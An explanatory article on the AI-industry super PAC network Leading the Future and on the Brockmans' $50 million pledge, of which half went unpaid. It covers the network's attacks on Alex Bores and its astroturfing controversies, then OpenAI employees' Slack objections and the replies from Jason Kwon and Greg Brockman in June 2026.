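# OpenAI employees' Slack messages about Leading the Future and Greg Brockman's unpaid $25 million

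## Leading the Future and the Brockmans' $50 million pledge, 2025

Leading the Future (LTF) is a network of US political groups that spends money on elections on behalf of the artificial intelligence industry. Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and his wife Anna were among its first large donors. They pledged $50 million and paid $25 million of it in 2025. In June 2026, after days of criticism from OpenAI employees on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, Brockman told them there that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time." The message became public on September 30, 2026, when The New York Times reported it (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). People still dispute how much the employees' criticism influenced the decision.

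### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) organizations

Federal law limits what one person may give to a candidate. The maximum was $3,300 each when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave to two Republican senators in October 2024, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

A donor who wants to spend millions can instead use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs mostly buy advertisements for or against candidates. They date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. A federal appeals court then struck down the limits on contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures, as USAFacts'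 *Super PAC definition* explains.

A super PAC can accept unlimited donations, but it must report who its donors are. A group that raises or spends more than $1,000 a year to influence federal elections must generally register, keep records and file reports, according to *Types of nonconnected PACs* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC, which enforces campaign finance law, publishes the reports on its website. The named donor is not always the original source of the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out, but a gift that a person makes directly will appear under that person's name.

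A 501(c)(4) organization, named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some political work, usually without naming its donors. Critics call such spending dark money. By Massoglia's count, groups that do not disclose their donors spent a record $1.9 billion on the 2024 election. Leading the Future includes both a 501(c)(4) and an organization that discloses its donors, so the public can trace only some of its money to named people.

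### The launch

The organizers announced the network on August 25, 2025. The business news site Georgia CEO reprinted their press release as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). In it, they said supporters had already committed more than $100 million. The main supporters they listed were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The super PACs would back or oppose candidates in primaries and general elections. The 501(c)(4) side would develop policy, score legislators and run "rapid response campaigns." The network would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

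Two political consultants run Leading the Future, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York, both Democrats. The network includes Think Big, a super PAC focused on Democrats, American Mission, a super PAC focused on Republicans, and Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs the lobbying and issue advertising, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

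Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported at the launch that in 2024 Fairshake had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a California Senate primary. A major crypto bill later became law. Another industry could easily conclude that it should support friends in both parties and defeat a few well-known opponents where every other legislator would see it.

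The AI industry wanted one set of federal rules instead of many state ones. Earlier in 2025, the House had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported the idea. In the Senate, all but one senator voted to remove it. Moffatt and Vlasto presented their network as the answer to "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and create a "patchwork of regulation." In October they added Build American AI, which was meant to advertise for the industry's program in Congress, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

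Vlasto has since described the aim more mildly, telling CNBC in July 2026 that the group wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation" and denying that it opposed state laws as such (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). One critic, Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, told Transformer that a few megadonors were "using [their] financial firepower to pressure candidates and officeholders in both parties" into following the industry's agenda, regardless of what voters wanted.

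The disagreement is about what a national framework would contain and when it would arrive. A strict federal law could replace state laws without leaving anyone less protected, but a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them would leave a gap, and the 2025 moratorium was roughly such a ban. Massoglia says it would have blocked state rules on discrimination by AI, manipulation of minors and transparency for consumers, among other things. Leading the Future and Build American AI spent $10 million in 2025 on a campaign for federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The critics' description fits Leading the Future's first year better than Vlasto's later one does, although the group moved in 2026 toward accepting some state laws.

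### The pledge

Two pledges made up nearly all of the $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, pledged $50 million, and the Brockmans pledged another $50 million. Massoglia noted in October 2025 that the Brockmans had no history of political giving near this scale.

Leading the Future said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. In February 2026 the super PAC told the Times that it expected the second installment in the first quarter, but the quarter ended without a payment.

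The Brockmans' first installment appears in the report the super PAC filed with the FEC on January 30, 2026. According to the Washington news outlet NOTUS, the report lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $12.5 million each. The super PAC received $50.3 million in 2025, so these four people supplied almost all of its money and the Brockmans supplied about half. FEC filings also give each donor's employer, even when the gift is personal. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on these filings, therefore lists "OPENAI" beside Brockman's name in its donor table.

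Leading the Future itself gave a much larger figure, saying it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. The difference presumably consists of unpaid pledges, including the Brockmans' second $25 million, and money in parts of the network that do not report to the FEC. The word "raised" in coverage of the group may therefore be misleading.

Some of the super PAC's money also went to places where it can't be traced further. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Build American AI and the two partisan super PACs in 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson later said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. The couple could have made no direct gifts and still have funded the group indirectly, because they supplied half of the money the super PAC had to give.

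In 2025 the Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. This gift was separate from their pledge to Leading the Future. Together with the $25 million they had already paid to Leading the Future, it brought their political giving for the year to $50 million. Paying the rest of the pledge would have brought the total to $75 million.

OpenAI has said that both gifts were personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), the company added that it had made no donation to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future's activities. Brockman has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. Private money can serve an employer's cause, but his explanation ties the gifts to the company more closely than OpenAI's own wording does,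 and it gave employees who disliked the spending a reason to regard it as their concern.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future named its first target. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former employee of the data company Palantir, was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Bores was a lead author of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which was aimed at the largest AI companies, including OpenAI. The bill required them to publish safety protocols against serious misuse of their technology, and it set reporting duties and penalties.

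Moffatt and Vlasto called the bill "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Think Big's first advertisements against Bores cost $118,350, a small sum for a network with about $50 million in the bank. Some of the network's advertising had little to do with AI and instead attacked Bores over Palantir's work for the immigration agency ICE. But Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir, and Bores says he left the company because of its ICE contract.

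Bores told Lapowsky that the main point of announcing a target a year before the general election was "to try to scare anyone else from taking action" (*The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile published by Transformer). The announcement also made Bores, a state legislator, nationally known as the AI industry's chosen enemy, which Leading the Future is unlikely to have wanted. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, put out a press release on the day of the announcement congratulating Bores on being targeted.

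The RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to soften its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The changes brought it close to California's SB 53. Leading the Future later supported the final version but continued to oppose Bores because, according to CNBC, he had pushed for the stronger one. It spent about $8 million against him, and he lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had co-sponsored the same act.

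### Brockman's colleagues, and Slack

The story involves two other OpenAI executives, Jason Kwon and Chris Lehane. Kwon is the chief strategy officer (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). Lehane is the chief global affairs officer and runs the company's policy work. He worked on damage control in the Clinton White House, then fought housing regulation for Airbnb and helped create Fairshake. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over global policy that August.

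Accounts differ on how large a role Lehane played in creating Leading the Future. OpenAI describes the smallest role, with a spokesperson saying that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and has no current involvement. Lapowsky wrote that the super PAC "was created with Lehane's input." Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes Lehane as one of a group that advised on creating the super PAC, its partisan affiliates and Build American AI, and reports a belief in AI policy circles that he picked Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked, which is suggestive but well short of confirmation. (Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which also funds a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.) The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains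 and the Trump Administration* (2026) credits Lehane with "setting up" the super PAC, but the Wall Street Journal reporting it cites puts him only in "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies.

OpenAI's head of policy advised on the founding of the super PAC, and OpenAI's president and his wife supplied half of its first-year money. The filings show no payment from the company, but an employee could reasonably think that OpenAI's connection to the super PAC went beyond the couple's personal donations.

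Some employees distrusted the policy team before Leading the Future existed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. A group of staff signed an open letter supporting the bill, and Kwon told employees in a note that they were welcome to sign. One former employee told Lapowsky that the policy operation "had gone too far off leash." The next month The New Yorker published a long profile of Lehane and his methods in the crypto campaign, and the former employee remembered colleagues being astonished by it.

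Arguments of this sort take place on Slack because nearly everything at OpenAI does. Slack sorts messages into channels, where colleagues can reply in threads. According to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025 after about a year, recalled receiving roughly ten emails in that time. The company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people over the same period. In a company of that size, a complaint in an open channel reaches anyone who follows it, including executives, while an email reaches only its recipients. Replies in the channel also stay there in writing.

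## First complaints and management's answers, February to May 2026

By February 2026 some OpenAI employees were complaining about the company's connection to Leading the Future. An FEC filing on January 30 had disclosed the Brockmans' $25 million gift, and the super PAC was already running ads against Alex Bores. Employees criticized the gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan cites. On February 12, Chris Lehane sent the staff a memo about political money.

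### Lehane's memo and Anthropic's gift

Lehane told employees that OpenAI was not contributing to political action committees or 501(c)(4) organizations, but that they could still support whomever they liked. In an interview for Gold's CNN report, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, he said that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending and that he thought AI policy should transcend "partisan politics."

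That reason is sensible, because a super PAC's donors don't necessarily choose which candidates it attacks or what its advertisements say, and a company that had donated would get some of the blame for both. But OpenAI was already getting the blame without having given anything. Under the memo, the company would keep its own money out of Leading the Future, but Brockman, its president, could still send another $25 million, which the super PAC was expecting. The remark about partisan politics was also awkward because the Brockmans had given $25 million to President Trump's main super PAC the year before.

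Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced on the same day that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a new 501(c)(4) that Republican and Democratic strategists run together. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations opposing AI safeguards, presumably referring mainly to Leading the Future. Public First Action would support transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Unlike Leading the Future, it would oppose federal preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards.

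Anthropic gave its own money under its own name and published its reasons, so an employee who disliked the gift knew who had made the decision and could argue with the reasons. OpenAI had given nothing, so it had no decision to defend. The largest political gifts that people associated with the company came from Greg Brockman, who could say they were a personal matter. An OpenAI employee who objected to them had no obvious place to complain.

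Anthropic's approach didn't keep the company out of election fights either. Within a week, Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores, which Bloomberg Government reported under the headline *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). When Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, it said in its announcement (2026) that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement did not include this restriction. Its effect is limited, because money for public education can free other money for campaigns.

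### Brockman's defense

WIRED published an interview with Greg Brockman about his political giving that same Thursday, February 12. Brockman said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* (2026). He presented himself as not very interested in politics and wanting the technology to benefit everyone. The interview apparently took place some time before it was published, because WIRED had to go back to him for comment on the killing of two people by federal agents in Minnesota in January. He replied only that AI was "a uniting technology." He was therefore probably not answering the February complaints, although employees would have read the interview on the day they got Lehane's memo.

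Brockman said that the gifts were personal and that they served OpenAI's mission. Both can be true, but his critics on staff found the combination hard to accept. If a colleague gives to a party because of views on taxes or abortion, most people at work will think it none of their business. But Brockman was claiming that his money advanced the mission everyone at the company is supposed to be working for. An employee could fairly ask whether attacking the sponsor of an AI safety law did advance it, and calling the gifts personal doesn't answer that question.

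Theodore Schleifer, who covers political money for The New York Times, was more cynical. He wrote that the point of a founder giving in a personal capacity is that "you can have it both ways", because the company can disown the gift when it causes trouble and take credit for it when that is convenient. Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, quotes the remark approvingly. Lovely later reported on the Slack messages for Semafor.

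The best defense of Brockman is that a donor's motive does not determine whose donation it is. Many people at OpenAI hold political views because of what they have learned in their jobs, and Lehane's memo protected their right to donate according to those views. If every gift motivated by OpenAI's mission counted as the company's, that would include a safety researcher's donation to Public First Action as well as Brockman's to Leading the Future. A better test is who paid and who decides how to spend the money. The filings show money from the Brockmans and none from the company. Roon, a pseudonymous employee and one of OpenAI's best-known voices online, also pointed out that Leading the Future and the company's policy team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues."

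The reply addresses the question of ownership, but employees also had to deal with the consequences. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, told Roon that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" when describing what Leading the Future wanted, because OpenAI's top executives funded it. No researcher's donation would have that effect. If Kasten was right, OpenAI's own lobbyists were competing with a louder group that legislators mistook for the company, and Lehane's memo could do little about that.

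### The second installment does not arrive

Leading the Future had forecast that the Brockmans would pay their second installment in the first quarter of 2026. The super PAC's next FEC report, made public on April 15, showed $25 million in new money for the quarter, "all from venture capital," according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) identified the donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They had now paid their full $50 million pledge, while the Brockmans had paid half of theirs. The Brockmans' share of the super PAC's receipts had fallen from about half to about a third.

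Leading the Future did not appear short of money. It had more than $51 million on hand and said its whole network had raised over $140 million. Stan notes that the second quarter also ended without a payment. Readers of the April filing could have seen that the money was late, but that did not mean Brockman had refused to pay, and he made no public announcement. The payment was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May, which matters to the later dispute about why it never came.

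### Influencers, AI reporters and the Bores advertisements

Meanwhile, critics were objecting to the content of Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores, such as the attacks over his past at Palantir. By February 19 the network had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages attacking him, about nine times the cost of its first round, Bloomberg Government reported.

The next controversy concerned Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Two investigations, a week apart in late April and early May, accused it or its contractors of hiding who was behind political messages.

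Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who writes about influencers, reported on one of these campaigns for WIRED after it offered her money to take part. Marketing agencies were proposing deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on the threat from China's technological rise. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese AI as a danger to Americans. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), the advocacy group that had congratulated Bores in November, said in a press release that part of the campaign sought "left-of-center" influencers with followings among women interested in lifestyle and family, and that the advertisements did not disclose who paid for them.

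The evidence for the campaign is good because Lorenz saw the offers firsthand. It is less certain how closely Leading the Future's leaders supervised it, though Transformer reports that the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two heads.

The other investigation, Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026), examined a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of OpenAI. The inquiry began when a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, to ask for a written interview. Johnston could find no such reporter. An AI-detection program classed 69 percent of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly AI-written. Detection programs can be wrong, but Johnston also found text in the site's public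 code for a button that generates a story draft and for an "AI interviewer" that collects quotations. The site's own automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, and the operators had published them anyway. Together, these findings would be hard to explain if people were writing the articles.

The link to Leading the Future was much weaker at first. Only four posts on X pointed to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, a Republican publicist, had written or shared two of them. Hynes's firm, Novus Public Affairs, lists Targeted Victory, which Zac Moffatt founded, as a client. This chain of business relationships does not include a payment. About 15 percent of the articles dealt with AI, while others favored drug makers, the crypto industry and Republican Senate candidates. That mix looks more like the work of a publicity firm with many clients than a site built for one super PAC.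 Johnston made the case conditionally ("If I'm right"), and Futurism, which covered the findings, called them "not a smoking gun."

Leading the Future then confirmed a connection, saying that a vendor had apparently used the platform "without our knowledge" and that the group had ended the vendor's engagement. No one has shown that Moffatt or Vlasto knew of the connection or ordered any article.

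Lorenz and Johnston later traced two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "John Doomer," posed as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman, "John Doomer" had posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911." In early June Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind such accounts. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, alleges that the accounts were meant to frame activists and call for political violence. The admission establishes who ran the accounts but not their purpose. Employees had already spoken to Lehane in May, so the admission could not have influenced what they said.

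The critics rarely distinguished OpenAI from Leading the Future. Johnston called it "OpenAI's super PAC" and wrote that the company appeared to be funding the fake reporters, which goes beyond the evidence. QuitGPT tells its readers that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the group. Strictly speaking, this was unfair to the company, but employees who had nothing to do with Leading the Future kept seeing their employer's name attached to the group's methods as a result.

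### The May meeting

In the spring, employees raised concerns with OpenAI's global affairs team, which Lehane runs, about the company's links to Leading the Future and some of the company's own policy positions. For example, employees had expressed disappointment that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It is not known whether the staff's objections caused the change. The global affairs team had the power to reconsider the company's position on the bill, but it had no power over Brockman's personal money.

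In May the employees met Lehane. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense and that they had pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. This is a single anonymous account, and it leaves out who attended and how Lehane responded. It is believable partly because OpenAI published a clarification soon afterward, on June 1. The account does not mention anyone asking Brockman to withhold the second installment.

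Lehane was poorly placed to give the reassurance because he had advised on the founding of Leading the Future. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote publicly that, as he understood it, the super PAC would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could shut it down. Page asked to be corrected if he was wrong. Lovely observes in Obsolete that nobody corrected him, but the lack of a correction on social media is weak evidence that he was right.

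### Lehane and Brockman distance themselves

Over the same weeks, Lehane gave interviews to WP Intelligence, WIRED and Punchbowl. He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics" of Leading the Future. He told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way" and was not currently involved with the group. The Tech Oversight Project, which regards the super PAC as Lehane's invention, reports that he said of it on another occasion, "That's not OpenAI." An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had provided no funding "or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. That statement is hard to reconcile with Lehane's help at Leading the Future's founding, unless advice doesn't count as support.

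Lehane also told WIRED that he had given the group no feedback since its launch and preferred to let it be "their own independent outside thing." So he was criticizing its tactics to reporters but, by his own account, had not complained to the people responsible. Super PAC rules forbid coordination with candidates, but they don't stop a donor's colleague from calling Vlasto to object. Lehane did have a reason not to call, because if the tactics had then changed, he would have proved his critics right about his influence. But employees who wanted the tactics to stop were left with an executive who also disliked the tactics but preferred to leave the group alone.

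Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, which is part of the network, had meanwhile described the relationship differently. On May 3 he wrote to Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say," though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto and not with him. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. Since no record of an OpenAI payment has emerged, Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, even though OpenAI had been asking everyone else to stop doing so.

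Transformer also noticed that the network's positions were moving toward OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, and after the bill had passed. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. The endorsement could mean that OpenAI's people had a say, as Leamer put it, or that the network did not want to keep fighting a bill that had already passed.

OpenAI had also been explaining its separation from super PACs to its own staff in internal posts. Lovely argues that employees were the most important audience. AI researchers are scarce and can easily leave, so on this view OpenAI had good reason to keep them from feeling responsible for Leading the Future, even if nobody in Washington believed the two were separate. No document confirms this reading of the executives' motives, but it fits how much effort they put into the subject that spring.

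Brockman's position also shifted slightly. In May he told an interviewer that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending, according to the Journal report that Stan cites. He did not take back what he had said in February, when he defended the gifts as good for OpenAI's mission, but he still had not paid the second $25 million.

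## The Slack thread of June 1 to 11, 2026

On June 1, 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a statement about the company and political money for employees on Slack. OpenAI published it the same day, which left little time to ask for changes, but employees objected in the thread. Kwon answered them on June 2, and Greg Brockman joined the thread on June 11 with the message about the $25 million.

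Shortly before the statement, on May 28, Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced its support for an Illinois AI bill, presumably SB 315, but objected to a requirement that outsiders audit the most powerful models. It warned that such audits could become "politicized or ineffective," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. OpenAI had recently endorsed SB 315, so anyone who took Build American AI for an OpenAI group would have concluded that OpenAI was trying to weaken a bill it claimed to support. Also on May 28, Brockman denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future and said the money came from him and his wife.

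### OpenAI's public statement

OpenAI said in the statement that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It also had no employee-funded PAC, which many companies use to pass voluntary staff contributions on to candidates. The company promised to be "transparent about it" if its approach changed.

OpenAI also said that employees could take part in politics as they liked, including by "donating or providing advice to candidates, campaigns, and political organizations," but that they spoke for themselves when they did. It acknowledged that their political activity could raise questions about what the company believed. The only outside group it named was Leading the Future (LTF), and it described the Brockmans' support for the group as personal. OpenAI said that it did not "direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations," and that no outside political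 group spoke for the company.

OpenAI ended by saying that groups that campaign on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should avoid astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support. It did not accuse Leading the Future by name. But journalists had spent the previous month writing about the network's paid influencers and an apparently automated news site, so most readers would have known which group OpenAI meant.

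The statement's claims about super PACs and candidates are its most solid, because anyone can check them, and no FEC filing shows a payment from OpenAI. The claim about visibility is much harder to assess. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, and the company's head of policy, Chris Lehane, had advised on the group's founding. OpenAI therefore had closer ties to the group than an ordinary outsider would, even if nobody there sent the company reports.

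OpenAI did not mention Lehane in the statement. The phrase about employees "providing advice" to political organizations closely describes what he did, but only a reader who already knew about his role would have noticed. It also treats his advice as a personal activity, like a researcher's weekend volunteering. That is a stretch, since advising on how the AI industry should organize itself politically is very close to his job. OpenAI published the statement under the heading "Global Affairs," which is also the name of his department.

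The June statement also left out nonprofits. It covered only super PACs, candidates and campaigns, whereas Lehane had told staff in February that OpenAI was not giving to political action committees or 501(c)(4) organizations. So the company publicly ruled out gifts that would have appeared in FEC filings anyway, but not gifts to nonprofits, which would not have. This was probably careless drafting, because an OpenAI spokesperson separately told WIRED that the company had not funded Build American AI, which is a 501(c)(4). The omission was still unfortunate, as became clear ten days later.

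OpenAI also did not mention the rest of the Brockmans' pledge. It wrote only that Leading the Future had "received support" from the couple, without giving an amount. The second installment, $25 million, was two months overdue by then. The statement did not tell employees whether the company's president was about to double his gift, which many of them presumably wanted to know. OpenAI could consistently reply that a personal donation is not the company's to announce.

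The statement also treated a very unusual gift as an ordinary one. Gizmodo found that Sam Altman's largest contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign. The Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future was more than 3,500 times Altman's largest gift. OpenAI can reasonably tell staff that everyone may donate as they please, but people in Washington could mistake a gift that large for company policy, which was not a risk with Lightcap's $3,500.

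### Public praise and criticism

Some employees publicly welcomed the statement. Transformer reported that Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, was "happy OpenAI put out this statement" and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show the statement to congressional aides. Jain read the passage on astroturfing as a criticism of Leading the Future's tactics, although OpenAI had worded it as a general rule.

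Jain's point was practical. Dave Kasten, the Washington policy strategist, had complained that congressional offices confused the super PAC's wishes with OpenAI's. An aide could quote a sentence from OpenAI's website in response, but that sentence did not explain why OpenAI's president associated with a group that OpenAI disowned.

The Tech Oversight Project called the statement "outright lies." Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, described OpenAI and Leading the Future as "two sides of the same coin" and argued that both opposed strong safety laws. The organization's press release contained no evidence that OpenAI had paid or directed the super PAC, and the claim about safety laws is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315. The organization had a stronger argument when it questioned how separate the two could be, since one OpenAI executive had helped plan the super PAC and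 another had helped fund it. OpenAI's statement did not mention Lehane, the executive who had helped plan it.

### The employees' objections

Employees were more critical on Slack. The thread is not public. Lovely based the Semafor report on a set of the internal messages but could not quote rank-and-file employees directly, so the report quotes Kwon and Brockman but only paraphrases the employees who challenged them. This makes it hard to judge how angry the employees were, how many took part, or whether anyone defended Brockman at length.

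Lovely also already had an opinion on the subject. On September 10, three weeks before the Semafor report, Lovely asked in Obsolete why people in Washington saw Leading the Future as "the ambassador of OpenAI's will," and answered by pointing to Brockman's donations. A reporter with that opinion might pick out the sharpest exchanges from a long thread. But Semafor prints its reporters' opinions under a separate heading, with another section for disagreement, and The New York Times had already published the most important message two days earlier. So there is little reason to doubt that the executives wrote what Lovely quotes, and the uncertainty is mostly about what else people wrote.

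One objection received 24 "agree" reactions. According to the news site Implicator's summary of Semafor's account, the objection was that aggressive politics could drive researchers to Anthropic and so slow OpenAI in the race to self-improving AI, meaning systems that can do AI research well enough to speed up the development of their successors. The first laboratory to build such systems might gain a lead that keeps growing.

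This was a clever argument to make to management, because nobody has to like the RAISE Act to accept it. An executive could think that Alex Bores had written a terrible law and deserved to lose his election, and still not want to lose good researchers over it. The argument also undercut Brockman's defense of the gifts. In February he had said they served OpenAI's mission, which would be hard to maintain if they were sending talent to a competitor.

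Anthropic, which had given $20 million to Public First Action in February, was attractive to researchers who wanted stricter rules, but that does not mean many people would move there because of Brockman's donations. Researchers also choose employers for pay, computing power, colleagues and the problems they get to work on, so the donations would matter mainly to those already close to leaving. The published accounts of the thread name nobody who had left for this reason.

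The effect on the race would then depend on who left. Most single departures from a company of thousands make no visible difference, but a few people lead work that others cannot easily take over. If AI research starts to speed itself up, a delay of a few months at the beginning could be a major setback. The employees therefore didn't need to predict a mass exodus. The risk they described could be serious even if it was unlikely, and it was nearly impossible for Kwon to disprove.

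It is a little odd that critics of Leading the Future made this case, because some of those most unhappy with the super PAC worked on AI safety, and a safety researcher might not mind a slower race to self-improving AI. The objection may have come from another part of the company, or whoever wrote it may have chosen the reason that management would find hardest to dismiss, but we can't tell which from a paraphrase.

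The 24 reactions show that more than one employee shared the objection, but they do not measure staff opinion. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so 24 people would have been less than 1 percent of them. Many employees probably never saw the thread, and some who agreed may not have wanted a senior executive to see their names attached to a criticism of the president. Others may have disagreed but kept quiet because arguing with a colleague takes more effort than clicking an icon.

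Other objections concerned OpenAI's brand and its senior staff. The worry about the brand was well supported, since the company's critics had been calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC," fairly or not. OpenAI's position was that employees speak for themselves when they donate or give political advice. That works well for a junior engineer but much less well for the president and the head of policy, who speak for the company as part of their jobs.

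### Kwon's reply and "a fraction" of the funding

Kwon replied on June 2 and conceded that OpenAI's reputation had been harmed. The company's public statement the day before had acknowledged only that personal political activity "can raise questions." Kwon was writing to people who faced those questions from friends, recruits and congressional aides, and it would have been difficult to tell them that nothing was wrong.

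Bruce Freed runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that presses companies to disclose their political spending. He told Fearn (2026), for the Inc. magazine article *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, that "contributions by top executives can pose a serious risk to a company." He thought boards should consider the reputational consequences when an executive's personal politics overlap with the company's regulatory interests. In Brockman's case the overlap was almost complete, because Leading the Future existed to influence the regulation of companies like OpenAI. Fearn added that a donor's politics are particularly difficult to separate from the company's interests when the donor is still its president and not a retired founder or a passive investor.

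Kwon also told employees that Brockman's money was only "a fraction" of Leading the Future's funding. This is literally true, but most people would take the phrase to mean a small part, and the filings do not support that.

The main super PAC had received $75.8 million by June 30, according to Fearn. The Brockmans' $25 million was 33 percent of this. The share was almost the same when Kwon wrote, because the super PAC took in only about half a million dollars between the end of March and the end of June. The Tech Oversight Project had also put the couple's share at "roughly one-third" in its reply to OpenAI's statement.

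Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, the same amount as the Brockmans. These three gifts made up $75 million of the $75.8 million, or about 99 percent. If the Brockmans had paid their second installment and nothing else had changed, they would have supplied $50 million out of $100.8 million, or about half.

Kwon may have been thinking of the whole network. Leading the Future said in April that it had raised more than $140 million across all its groups, and $25 million is less than 18 percent of that. This calculation is the most favorable to him, but the network's total appears to include pledges, and one of them may be the second $25 million that the Brockmans had not paid. If so, that pledge should also count toward the couple's contribution, which raises their share to about 36 percent. Leading the Future has not published a breakdown that would show which figure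 is right. The Brockmans' share is substantial on any of these calculations.

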